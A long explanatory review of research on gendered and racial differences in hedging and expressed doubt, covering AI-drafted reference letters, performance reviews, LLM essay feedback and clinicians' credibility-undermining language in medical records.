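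None of the three differences reappeared in the Alex letters. Instead, the letters for women used more "prosocial" words such as "dependable" and "loyal", whose share had been almost identical for Hannah and Eric in the first run. Kaplan and colleagues corrected their results for the number of comparisons, and none of the differences Mao and colleagues found would remain statistically significant after the same correction. Mao and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT's letters contain "systematic" gender-based differences is therefore stronger than their data support.

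Negations are worth examining in a larger study. Both times, the women's letters had about one more negation for every three letters, though neither difference was significant. Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because a negation can express strong praise, as in "I cannot recommend her highly enough".

The names are a further limitation because Hannah and Eric could differ in ways unrelated to gender, as Mary and James may have. The Alex letters largely avoid this problem, and they show no significant difference in any of the four categories. Mao and colleagues also generated only one letter per prompt in each version, so their results don't show how much ChatGPT's hedging varies when the prompt stays the same.

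ChatGPT may not have had a bias to copy in this field. Burkhart and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for women in the letters that orthopaedic surgeons write themselves. A field in which human writers do express more doubt about women would be a harder test.

### What word counts miss

Even a much larger count of tentative words would miss faint praise and omissions. A closing line like "She attended every session and was always polite to staff" has a positive tone and no tentative words or negation, yet a residency director would read it as a warning. If a chatbot ended Eric's letter with "I recommend him without reservation" and left that line out of Hannah's, the count would be the same for both.

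Word lists can also count phrases as tentative when they express no doubt about the candidate. "May" is on the tentative list, so "you may contact me by email" counts the same as "she may struggle with research". Each letter has only about three tentative words, so a few stock phrases like this could make up much of the total.

Wan and Chang tested word matching on a related task, labeling sentences as agentic or communal. On their set of 3,724 labeled sentences, matching words against lists gave the right label 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on labeled examples was right 92% of the time. No one has measured how well LIWC's tentative list identifies hedges in AI-drafted letters, and "may" and "might" are easier to spot than agentic language. But the result is a good reason to have people, or a carefully checked model, read the letters.

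No published study appears to have coded AI-drafted letters for the four types of doubt raiser. The closest is *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, an April 2026 conference paper that coded the themes of ChatGPT letters for fictional students and asked faculty to guess each student's race and gender without seeing the name. The abstract reports that the letters differed depending on details as small as a last name, but it gives no figures and does not mention doubt. Correct guesses would show only that the letters differed, not which group they favored.

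Readers' overall ratings would also reflect faint praise and omissions. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings, though not to compare groups. For each of seven applicants to a family medicine residency, the researchers took two letters written by people and had ChatGPT-3.5 write a third. Eight faculty members, who did not know that AI had written any of the letters, rated the quality of each from 1 to 5.

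| Applicants | Letters by people | Letters by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring | 2.85 | 4.17 |
| Higher-scoring | 3.63 | 4.13 |

The human letters were noticeably better for the stronger applicants, while ChatGPT's were equally good for both groups. This could be because ChatGPT writes more polished prose, since the instructions told the raters to judge the letter and not the applicant. The model also saw only the qualifications that applicants had highlighted in their own personal statements, so it had no weaknesses to mention. With seven applicants, the result is tentative in any case. A Canadian comparison of 13 letters, described in AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, even found that three program directors preferred the human versions. (The AAMC is the Association of American Medical Colleges.)

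If chatbots do flatten letters into uniform praise, they might hedge equally about women and men only because they hardly hedge about anyone. That would protect women from unwarranted doubt, but it would also remove the warranted doubt that a residency program needs. A better test would give the model a mixed record, with a failed exam or a short acquaintance, and check whether it softens or stresses the weakness equally for a woman's name and a man's.

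### Race and nationality

Wan and Chang also ran the largest test of racial differences in AI-drafted letters. They tested 2023 and 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral with 2,400 prompts that stated a person's race, gender and other details such as name and occupation. Letters for White people contained the most agentic language and letters for Black people the least. Within each racial group, letters for men were more agentic than letters for women. In all three models, the differences between racial groups were smaller than the difference between men and women.

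These results concern agentic language, not doubt. The design also differs from normal use. A professor who asks a chatbot for a letter will usually provide some facts about the student and will rarely state the student's race, although a name can suggest it.

Newer evidence on ethnicity comes from résumés rather than letters. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by several families of language models and found that they were about equally long for people with German and Turkish names. However, résumés are poor evidence of how models express doubt about people, because they list facts and rarely evaluate anyone.

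No published test appears to have compared hedging in AI-drafted letters by race, and none appears to have varied the candidate's nationality. Nationality could matter even if gender does not. For instance, a model might add "her English is quite good" to a letter for a student with a foreign name, even though the prompt didn't mention language. The newest model with published results on hedging by gender is ChatGPT-5.0, which Mao and colleagues used in October 2025. No such results seem to exist for models released in 2026.

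### Letters built from a writer's own notes

Many professors now use chatbots in ways that none of these experiments reproduced, and AAMC describes two of them. Ronald Rodriguez, a professor of urology in Texas, has an AI tool write a draft from his unordered observations about a student, which takes about 30 seconds. He then asks for several revisions and edits the result. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who directs a critical care clerkship at Emory University, writes the letter herself as rough bullet points and has Microsoft Copilot turn them into paragraphs.

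In both cases the model starts with the professor's opinion of the student, including any doubts. Suppose the notes include "great with patients, not sure about research". The model might keep the doubt ("I am less certain of her research ability"), soften it ("she is continuing to develop as a researcher") or drop it. Letters could then express more doubt about women because the professor hedged more in notes about them and the model copied the hedges, or because the notes were equally hedged and the model dropped the hedges more often for men.

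The wording of a request can affect a draft. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gave four models requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, phrased in styles associated with women or with men. A style associated with women, which includes more hedging, led to less formal and usually simpler drafts. The experiment varied the requester's style, not the gender of the person described, and did not include reference letters. Still, it suggests that two professors who think equally well of a student may get different kinds of letters if one writes tentative notes and the other writes blunt ones.

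No one appears to have published a test that gives a model the same hedged notes under two names and counts the hedges that remain in each letter. The biographies Wan and colleagues used are the closest to such notes, but they contain facts about a career and no referee's reservations.

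## Performance reviews and written feedback

Employees use performance reviews to learn what to improve, and companies use them to decide whom to promote. Managers' reviews of women tend to contain vaguer praise and softer criticism than their reviews of men, although researchers have rarely counted the hedges. Only a software vendor appears to have tested AI-drafted reviews at any scale. The best controlled evidence on AI comes from feedback on student essays. Models praised some groups more and criticized them less, which can hold people back even when the feedback contains no hedges.

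### Reviews written by managers

The most detailed study of managers' wording comes from one Fortune 500 technology company. Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, coded written reviews for 88 attributes and compared them with the employees' numeric ratings. Managers credited women and men with technical ability equally often, but they saw women as too aggressive and men as too soft. Descriptions of "taking charge" were associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women.

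Nittle (2021), in *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, quotes Correll as saying that the larger biases concerned personality, future potential and who is exceptional. A manager would naturally hedge about potential, because they can only guess at it. "She could lead a team one day" and "he will lead a team one day" may rest on the same evidence. But neither account gives a count of hedges, so the bias about potential may have taken another form.

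Nittle also writes that managers avoided harsh criticism of women and softened what they did write with light praise, then rated the same women lower than the comments implied. Counting hedges would miss this mismatch, which leaves a woman with a poor rating and no usable explanation for it. AI drafting could widen the gap between comments and ratings at companies like JPMorgan Chase, which allows AI for comments but not for scores.

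These data are observational, so they can't show whether "too aggressive" was sometimes accurate. *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, by Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, also complicates the finding about taking charge. In reviews annotated by expert linguists, it found that agentic language benefited women more than men, especially women who outperformed. Whether managers discount a forceful description of a woman may depend on the company.

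Vague praise resembles faint praise because it gives the reader nothing to check. Korn Ferry reports that Correll and Caroline Simard examined more than 200 reviews and found vague praise for 57% of women and 43% of men. According to Slate (2016), the reviews came from three technology companies and a professional services firm, and the men's contained more detailed advice. The two percentages add up to 100, so they may instead be women's and men's shares of all the vague praise. In that case, if the sample had equal numbers of women and men, women would have received about a third more of it than men, on average. If women made up 57% of the sample, the average would be the same for both.

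Business Insider's *Stanford researchers analyzed the language in 125 performance reviews* reports that, at one technology company, women's reviews had 2.39 times as many references to team accomplishments as men's. Men were more than three times as likely to receive comments about a business outcome. Crediting the team can raise doubt even without a hedge, because a promotion panel can't tell from "her team finished the migration early" what she did.

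Women may also receive less criticism, or less feedback they can use. In a survey summarized by the World Economic Forum (2016), women were more than 20% less likely than men to receive difficult feedback that would help them improve. In *Taking the Time*, Nelson, Brewer and colleagues (2023) examined 33,456 workplace assessments made in the moment. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, women were less likely to receive meaningful evaluations whatever their supervisor's gender, although female supervisors gave more thorough feedback.

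Some of the starkest figures come from people who sell software for writing reviews, so they deserve less weight. In Fortune (2014), Kieran Snyder, a linguist and co-founder of the software company Textio, analyzed 248 reviews volunteered by 105 men and 75 women. She found "abrasive" used 17 times to describe 13 women and never to describe a man, but warned that men might have removed criticism before sharing their reviews. Textio later analyzed more than 23,000 reviews from 250 workplaces, and Fortune (2024) reported that managers had described nearly a third of women as opinionated, compared with 4% of men. These comments may well be unfair, but they are not evidence of unequal hedging, because a statement like "She is abrasive" expresses no uncertainty.

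Evidence on race is more limited and also comes from Textio. Snyder and Lee (2022), in *No more ‘abrasive,’ ‘opinionated,’ or ‘nice’*, report that Black and Latino workers, women and older workers received the lowest-quality feedback. Low-quality feedback could be vague, personal or impossible to act on, and it need not contain hedges.

### Vendor tests of AI-drafted reviews

Textio (2023) gave ChatGPT only brief information about employees in a range of jobs and asked it to write feedback for them. In a test of 150 prompts with the pronouns swapped, more than 80% of the results were substantially the same for women and men. The women's reviews were about 15% longer, though the extra words could be praise, criticism or caveats. Textio sells a competing product and has a reason to find fault with ChatGPT, so its mostly reassuring result is more credible than an alarming one would have been.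 But the model is old, and Textio did not count hedges.

In another test, Textio asked ChatGPT to remove bias from written feedback. ChatGPT rarely removed comments about personality and instead made them more formal. A manager's offhand remark that someone is "a bit much" could therefore end up in the personnel file in official-sounding language.

An LSE blog post compares ChatGPT's reviews of two accounts managers, John and Jane, but a single pair of drafts is only anecdotal evidence. No academic study appears to have run a proper name-swap test on performance reviews.

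Such a test may not reproduce the bias in human reviews. Knowledge at Wharton describes hiring experiments that changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and people of color above White men. A model that gives a woman a higher score could still describe her more tentatively, but the direction of any bias needs to be measured.

### Gender cues in feedback on essays

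Feedback on student essays is the closest substitute for performance reviews that researchers have tested under controlled conditions. Unlike a review, it addresses the student, and nobody uses it to decide on a promotion.

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested six models on 600 real student essays, half with male words and half with female words. They signaled gender in two ways. In the implicit test, they swapped the gendered words, so that "a woman is late to work" became "a man is late to work". In the explicit test, they left the essay unchanged and told the model that the author was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. As a repeat baseline, they ran the 300 original essays with male words a second time to measure how much drafts differ when nothing has changed.

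A separate model converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. Du and colleagues measured the average distance between two sets of feedback, then shuffled the labels 5,000 times to see what distance would arise by chance. The table shows the real distance minus the shuffled one.

| Model | Same essays run twice | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John compared with Emily |
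|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.0002 | 0.0094 | −0.0002 | 0.0070 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.0001 | 0.0091 | −0.0013 | 0.0164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0000 | 0.0084 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | −0.0001 | 0.0076 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0002 | 0.0107 | −0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | −0.0003 | 0.0295 |

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, with effect sizes (*d*) between 0.26 and 0.29. The reverse change had no significant effect on this measure. Naming the author as John or Emily mattered for only three models, with a *d* of 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. Each of these shifts was at least 25 times the same model's repeat baseline. Three of the baseline differences were statistically significant in the published table (the paper's text mentions only two), but they are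 too small to matter.

A distance measures how much two sets of feedback differ, but not which students fared worse. In the implicit test, the gendered words often describe people in the essay rather than its author, so the shift doesn't show that models treat female students differently. Some of the shift may come from quotation, since feedback that mentions "Seagoing Cowgirls" instead of "Seagoing Cowboys", or greets Emily instead of John, will differ even when the judgment is identical. Neither quotation nor a simple gender bias explains why only one direction of swap had an effect, because a gender bias should also show up when female words become male.

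The baseline is also puzzling because GPT-5 mini's two runs on the same essays were 0.1610 apart on average, and 0.1612 apart after the shuffling, which mixes feedback on different essays. Two sets of comments on one essay should be much more alike than comments on different essays, so the calculation may not have kept the matching drafts together. The results are better evidence of a shift than of its size.

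Du and colleagues examined samples of 50 from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to see how the feedback differed, drawing them from comparisons where the difference was clear. They report that boys received more optional suggestions ("you could...") and girls more commands ("avoid overly complex sentences"). GPT-4o mini used almost as many supportive phrases for Emily (27.1 per 100 words) as for John (28.0). Alex received the fewest (25.5), which makes it hard to argue that the model used fewer of them specifically for girls.

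The "could" in "you could add an example" is a hedge, but it leaves the choice to the student and doesn't question the student's ability. Hedges in feedback can be a sign of respect, while extra hedges in a reference letter usually count against the person. An auditor who only counted hedges might therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

### Praise and withheld criticism

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, found hedges used in this respectful way. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) comment on 600 eighth-grade essays, with a sentence about the student added to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White." They looked for words that were significantly more common in one set of comments than in the other.

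Comments for students whom the prompt described as high achievers used "consider", "might" and "potential" more often, while comments for low achievers used "should", "avoid" and "error" more often. The models apparently gave high achievers choices and low achievers instructions. "Consider" and "may" were also more common in comments for girls than for boys, the opposite of what Du and colleagues reported, so it is unclear from the two studies which gender receives more hedged suggestions.

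The results on praise are more consistent. Comments for Black students contained more words like "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear", than comments for White students. Tan and colleagues conclude that students labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism for the same essays. The researchers connect this to research on human teachers, especially White teachers, who overpraise minority students and avoid substantive criticism for fear of appearing racist.

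Suppose two analysts hand in the same flawed forecast. One review reads, "The forecast left out renewals. Add them next quarter." The other reads, "Brings great energy and a valuable perspective." The second is warmer and contains no hedge, but only the first analyst learns what to fix. A promotion panel may take the warm review at face value, which would help the second analyst this year, or notice that it doesn't assess the work and treat it as faint praise.

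Tan and colleagues' evidence for withheld criticism is only suggestive. They inferred it from word frequencies and from reading examples, without counting how many comments were critical. They also found that describing a student as Black raised the share of words typical of that condition from about 1.0% to 2.9%, while describing a student as female raised the share of words typical of that condition only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Some increase was guaranteed, because they had picked those words for differing between the conditions. The word lists also depended on the assignment. For race and gender, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both essay topics, although many of the others were near-synonyms.

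Most importantly for performance reviews, the effects were smaller and less consistent when the prompt contained only a name, as when a manager types "write a review for Lakisha." A tool that reads personnel records could also have access to the employee's race, and the results for explicit labels would then be the better guide.

### Hedging by managers and candidates

A model can also react to hedges in the text it receives, whoever wrote them. In *It's How You Ask*, requests in the more hedged style associated with women led to plainer, less formal drafts. Adding a typically male or female sign-off name had virtually no effect, and the difference between the styles remained.

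The paper's abstract describes responses to the style associated with women as shorter, but word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. A score for how confident and authoritative the text sounds did not differ significantly, so the paper provides no evidence that a tentative request produces a tentative draft. Some of the drop in formality may come from conversational text around the document. In the paper's example, the response to a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" included a friendly introduction before the email.

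Even so, the result suggests that drafts could differ for reasons unrelated to the employee's identity. A manager who writes tentatively might get plainer drafts about everyone on the team. This would disadvantage a group of employees only if its members were more likely to work for such managers. A name-swap test would miss this effect because both versions of the prompt would share the manager's phrasing.

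The person being evaluated can hedge too, and models may score them lower for it. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, prepared a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 job interview questions. Seven models, in the role of hiring manager, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20% below the 3.28 average for confident ones. (The paper's figure of 25.6% appears to divide the gap by the lower score.) Every model scored the confident answers higher, and the gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.3 points.

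The answers were meant to have the same content, but some of the confident ones contain more detail. When asked about juggling several projects, the hedging candidate says they try to prioritize by urgency and impact, while the confident one says they use task management tools and allocate time to each project. Part of the gap could therefore come from the extra detail rather than the confident wording.

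The prompts did not mention gender. Kharchenko and colleagues argue that the penalty would fall on women because they hedge more, and cite a study in which female interviewees used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The difference is roughly one hedge every 560 words, or several minutes of speech. A hedging penalty could badly hurt someone who hedges constantly, but a difference this small would barely change women's average score.

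A drafting tool can also turn an employee's own hedging into apparent doubt about her. Many companies ask employees to assess themselves before the manager writes anything. An employee might write, "I think I helped the team meet its deadline," and the tool could turn this into "She appears to have contributed to meeting the deadline." Her modesty would then look like her manager's doubt. No study appears to have traced a hedge from a self-assessment into a manager's review. The only safeguard would be a manager who saw her do the work and corrects the sentence.

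## Disbelief in medical records written by clinicians

Much of a clinical note repeats what the patient said, and the wording can show whether the clinician believed it. In US records, words of disbelief appear somewhat more often in notes about Black patients than about White patients. The evidence that they appear more often in notes about women than about men is weak. Results for Hispanic and Asian patients are mixed or show fewer such words than for White patients. None of the studies could check whether each expression of doubt was justified.

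### How a note signals disbelief

Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, studied 600 notes that 138 physicians had written at an urban clinic in 2017. Two of the researchers read the notes in batches of 100 and collected every passage that seemed positive or negative about the patient, until a new batch produced no new themes. Disbelief was one of the negative themes.

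Clinicians signal disbelief most plainly with words like "claims", "insists" or "supposedly". One physician wrote that a patient "insists she gets sick from vaccines." Quotation marks can also signal disbelief, as in "She takes albuterol for 'chronic bronchitis,'" where they cast doubt on the diagnosis and make the patient look misinformed. But quotation marks are ambiguous, because medical schools also encourage students to record a patient's own words.

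Evidentials, words that show where a claim came from, can signal disbelief more subtly. *Beyond Words*, a paper about teaching medical students to write notes, contrasts a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain." Only the patient can rate his own pain, so "stating" gives the next clinician no extra information, but it may suggest that the writer had reservations.

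Clinicians also comment directly on how well a patient explains what happened. In medical notes, the "historian" is the person giving the medical history, usually the patient. Clinicians call this person a "poor historian" if they consider the account unreliable and a "good historian" if they trust it.

### Testimonial injustice

Researchers often describe unequal disbelief with the philosophical term "testimonial injustice", which Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which Tom Robinson, a Black man, is accused of raping a White woman. His lawyer shows that her attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-White jury convicts him. In Fricker's reading, the jurors are so prejudiced that they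 sincerely disbelieve him.

By Fricker's standard, listeners should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so giving someone little credibility is not always unjust. She also does not count honest mistakes as testimonial injustice. In her example, a philosopher discounts a colleague's opinion on ethics because a university website mistakenly lists the colleague, an ethicist, under medicine. The colleague gets less credibility than he deserves, but not because of prejudice.

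This definition is hard to apply to a single note. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argue that nobody can confidently verify an individual case. That would require showing that the listener was prejudiced, that the prejudice caused the disbelief and that the speaker deserved more credibility. Counting words across thousands of notes can reveal a pattern without accusing any one doctor. But, as with hedging rates, a gap between two groups doesn't show whether the extra doubt was warranted.

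### The first count

Mary Catherine Beach, Somnath Saha and colleagues named their 2021 study *Testimonial Injustice*, after Fricker's term. They read 600 notes from an internal medicine clinic, apparently the same sample that Park and colleagues used, then searched the clinic's other notes from 2017 for quotation marks, judgment words such as "claims" and "insists", and evidentials. The search covered 9,251 notes by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients, of whom 74% were Black and 58% were women.

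All three markers were more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. The odds of a note containing at least one quotation were 48% higher for Black patients (odds ratio 1.48, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.83), and the odds of it containing at least one judgment word were 25% higher (odds ratio 1.25, 1.02 to 1.53). For evidentials, the regression coefficient was 0.32 (0.17 to 0.47).

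The study's evidence about women is thin, although its full title refers to "Black Patients and Women". Notes about women were more likely than notes about men to contain a quotation (odds ratio 1.22), but the use of judgment words and evidentials did not differ significantly.

The software counted words and sentence patterns, and nobody appears to have measured how often its matches really expressed doubt. This weakness was common in early work. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies published through April 2022 and found that only one, a different study from this one, had measured the accuracy of its automated detection.

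### Thirteen million notes

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) addressed that weakness in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, a much larger study of 13,065,081 notes about 1,537,587 patients. The notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynecology. Between 2016 and 2023, 12,027 clinicians wrote them at a mid-Atlantic US health system with five hospitals and many outpatient practices.

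The researchers looked for two kinds of language that undermine a patient's credibility. Words like "claims", "insists", "adamant", "malingering" and "drug seeking" cast doubt on the patient's sincerity, while "poor historian" and its variants cast doubt on their competence to give an accurate account. The researchers counted only phrases like "good historian" as supporting credibility, because clinicians have no standard way of noting that a patient is honest.

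At least two people read each of 2,337 excerpts containing terms such as "insists" and decided whether it concerned credibility, because a simple word search would have produced many false matches. "He insists he has stopped drinking" questions a patient's honesty, for instance, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" makes him sound demanding. The readers agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then trained a language model on the labeled excerpts. It classified 92% of test excerpts correctly, and its F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases, ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 out of 1.

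Undermining language appeared in 0.82% of notes and supporting language in 0.26%. The table compares each group with White patients, using odds ratios adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, substance use disorder, severe mental illness, hospital department and type of clinician.

| Patients | Any undermining language | Sincerity questioned | Competence questioned | "Good historian" |
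|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 (1.27–1.32) | 1.16 (1.14–1.19) | 1.50 (1.47–1.54) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) |
| Hispanic | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 1.20 (1.13–1.27) | 0.95 (0.89–1.02) |
| Asian | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) | 0.95 (0.89–1.01) | 1.30 (1.23–1.38) |

Clinicians undermined Black patients' credibility more often than White patients' and supported it less often. They questioned Hispanic patients' sincerity less often than White patients' but their competence more often, differences that are not visible in the overall result, which is near 1. Asian patients fared better than White patients on three of the four measures and about the same on the fourth.

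The differences are small in absolute terms. By the published counts, about 7 in 1,000 notes about White patients contained undermining language. Odds 29% higher would mean 2 more per 1,000. There were 45,536 such notes about Black patients and 53,616 about White patients, so without adjustment, at most 11% of Black patients and 6% of White patients can have had one. Beach and colleagues reply that the explicit words are the "tip of an iceberg" and that clinicians express much more doubt in ways the model was not designed to detect. That is plausible, but their data can't show whether this other doubt is as unequal as the explicit words.

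The evidence on sincerity is weaker than the narrow confidence intervals suggest. Before adjustment, the odds that a clinician questioned the patient's sincerity in a note were 65% higher for Black patients. After adjustment for differences in things like insurance, diagnoses and department, the odds were 16% higher, so those differences accounted for about three-quarters of the gap. Adjusting for more detailed information, such as the severity of a patient's substance use, might have reduced the gap further. But if clinicians are too quick to diagnose Black patients with substance use disorder, adjusting for that diagnosis hides part of the bias.

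The gap in competence hardly changed, from 46% to 50%. However, "poor historian" is the phrase most likely to have a medical explanation, because a patient with dementia or delirium may be unable to give a clear account. The researchers did not adjust for either condition. Beach and colleagues also suggest that some clinicians may write "poor historian" when they have taken a poor history themselves. In that case, the phrase would partly reflect bad communication with Black patients, which is a different problem from disbelief.

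Every undermining term was more common in notes about Black patients except "drug seeking" and "narcotic seeking", which were less common. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these two terms because they know the stereotype. They also suggest that clinicians call Asian patients "good historians" because they expect people who seem foreign to communicate badly and are pleasantly surprised. They tested neither explanation.

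### Other hospitals and other groups

*Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference in doubt language between the records of Black and White patients. The study covered 11,630 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers started with six doubt words, including "claimed" and "insists", expanded the list and trained a model to recognize which uses expressed doubt. The model was right 86% of the time but missed 29% of the uses that did express doubt.

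Doubt markers were 1.06 times as frequent for Black patients as for White patients (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.27). The interval includes both no difference and the ratio of 1.16 that Beach and colleagues found for sincerity, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

In *Testimonial Injustice*, men's records had 1.25 times as many doubt markers as women's, the opposite of what the title implies. Walker and colleagues suggest that alcohol and drug problems, which are more common among men, may explain the difference. Their model compared one characteristic at a time, so it could not separate the effect of being a man from the effect of having such a problem.

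Differences associated with certain conditions and with insurance were much larger. Doubt markers were 3.8 times as frequent for patients with opioid use disorder as for those without it, and 4.9 times as frequent for uninsured patients as for privately insured ones, although only 107 patients were uninsured. Social workers used doubt markers about five times as often as physicians did, probably in part because social workers often record family circumstances and past events that they can't verify.

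Doubt markers were also heavily concentrated in the records of a few patients. Walker and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a medical team comes to share a stereotype, and note that clinicians copy text from earlier notes. But the same concentration would appear if a few patients gave contradictory accounts.

How a patient was injured may also affect whether staff believe them. *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* compared the records of people injured by violence with those of people injured in car crashes, and found that staff questioned the credibility of the violence survivors more often. One note described a man who "states he cannot lift his right arm", then added that he had used both arms to pull himself up in bed earlier that day. The note expresses doubt, but it also records an observation that a rehabilitation doctor would want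 to know about.

Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and, in the United States, mainly affects Black people. The most recent evidence on how clinicians describe these patients covers negative descriptions in general, not only disbelief. HealthDay (2026) reports that Austin Wesevich and colleagues analyzed 39,871 notes and found more negative descriptors for patients with the disease than for Black patients without it. Race alone can't explain that difference. UChicago Medicine's *Opioid use stigma may underlie clinician biases* points to the stigma of opioid treatment as a possible reason. It adds that someone in constant pain may not show the signs clinicians expect during a flare, so a true report of pain is easy to disbelieve.

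### Ordinary attribution and warranted doubt

The main objection to this research is that "patient states" usually means only that the patient said so. Clinicians learn to separate what a patient told them from what they saw or measured, and words like "denies" and "complains" have appeared in medical writing for nearly 200 years. Saha, who worked on the 2021 count, told EHRIntelligence that some of the language reflects how clinicians learn to write notes.

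The objection applies most strongly to *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024), by Lee, Aysola and colleagues. They searched 54,936 hospital admission notes for 13 terms and found at least one in 71% of them. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in 42% of notes, and "states" in 21%. "Claims", the clearest sign of disbelief, appeared in only 0.27%. Notes about Black patients had 21% higher odds of containing at least one term than notes about White patients, or roughly 73% of notes compared with 69%.

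Lee and colleagues concede that the words may not reflect what clinicians think and may not convey doubt to readers. They argue that even an innocuous word should be equally common in notes about both groups. To check whether notes about Black patients were written differently in general, they also counted words like "a" and "the" and found no difference by race.

That check doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that notes about Black patients might contain more "reports" because more of the information came from the patient. The check would miss this because "the" is common whether a paragraph describes the patient's story or a scan. The difference could arise if Black patients more often arrived through the emergency department, where staff may have little else to go on. The researchers did not adjust for the route of admission. A better measure would be the share of patient-reported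 facts that carry an evidential.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The odds were 21% higher for Black patients when all the listed terms were counted, but 41% higher for evidentials alone. The only other terms on the list, "claims" and "believes", appeared in fewer than 1% of notes, so the two figures should have been nearly the same. Both are higher for Black patients, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

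Deleting evidentials would be a mistake. Lee and colleagues, for example, suggest replacing "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications" as a more neutral alternative, but a doctor who did not watch her take them cannot know that she did. If her blood pressure is still high, the next doctor needs to know that her word is the only evidence, because the problem may be missed pills rather than the dose. An evidential is warranted here in a way that it isn't for a pain score.

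Explicit doubt can be warranted. One physician in Park and colleagues' sample tested a patient by listing invented drug names, which the patient reported taking. Beach told Medical Xpress (2021) that patients are sometimes mistaken or even deceptive, but that clinicians who know about racial bias should question their own impressions first.

In the 2025 study, Beach and colleagues dropped quotation marks and evidentials because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt, and they trained the model to ignore irrelevant uses of the remaining words. They say they can't call any individual clinician biased for using one of these words, and they don't want to stop clinicians from recording justified doubt. For a patient who can't explain what happened, they suggest a specific statement such as "patient unable to provide a complete history" instead of a label like "poor historian".

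How common the problem appears depends heavily on how researchers define it. Beach and colleagues found undermining language in 0.82% of the notes they studied, while Lee and colleagues found their terms in 71%. Estimates for stigmatizing language, which includes blame and disparagement as well as disbelief, vary almost as widely. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found it in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on their type.

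The direction of the racial gap is more consistent. Himmelstein and colleagues found that stigmatizing language was 0.67 percentage points more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, and less common in notes about Asian patients. In *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language*, notes about Black and Hispanic patients had up to 9% higher odds of containing such language. These results support the view that notes about Black patients are generally less favorable, but much of the language expresses blame ("noncompliant", "refused") rather than disbelief.

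### Effects on care

The best evidence that such wording changes treatment is an experiment led by Anna Goddu, described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018). The researchers randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents to read one of two notes, with the same medical facts, about a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to an emergency department in pain. In the neutral note, he "still has 10/10 pain", while in the stigmatizing note, he was insisting that his pain was "still a 10".

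Readers of the stigmatizing note had a worse opinion of the patient than readers of the neutral note (20.3 versus 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35). The participants included about 180 residents, who also chose pain medication. Those who read the stigmatizing note treated the pain less aggressively (an average of 4.7 versus 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). More than half of the stigmatizing note's readers thought its author had a negative attitude toward the patient. Recognizing the tone evidently did not cancel its effect, since the residents as a group still chose weaker treatment.

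The experiment shows that a hostile note can reduce treatment, but not that words expressing doubt can do so on their own, because the notes differed in about 20 ways. The stigmatizing one also called the patient "narcotic dependent" and mentioned that he had been hanging out outside a McDonald's. A single "claims" in an otherwise neutral note would presumably have a much smaller effect. Measuring that effect would take an experiment like Madera and colleagues' test of reference letters, which changed only one sentence.

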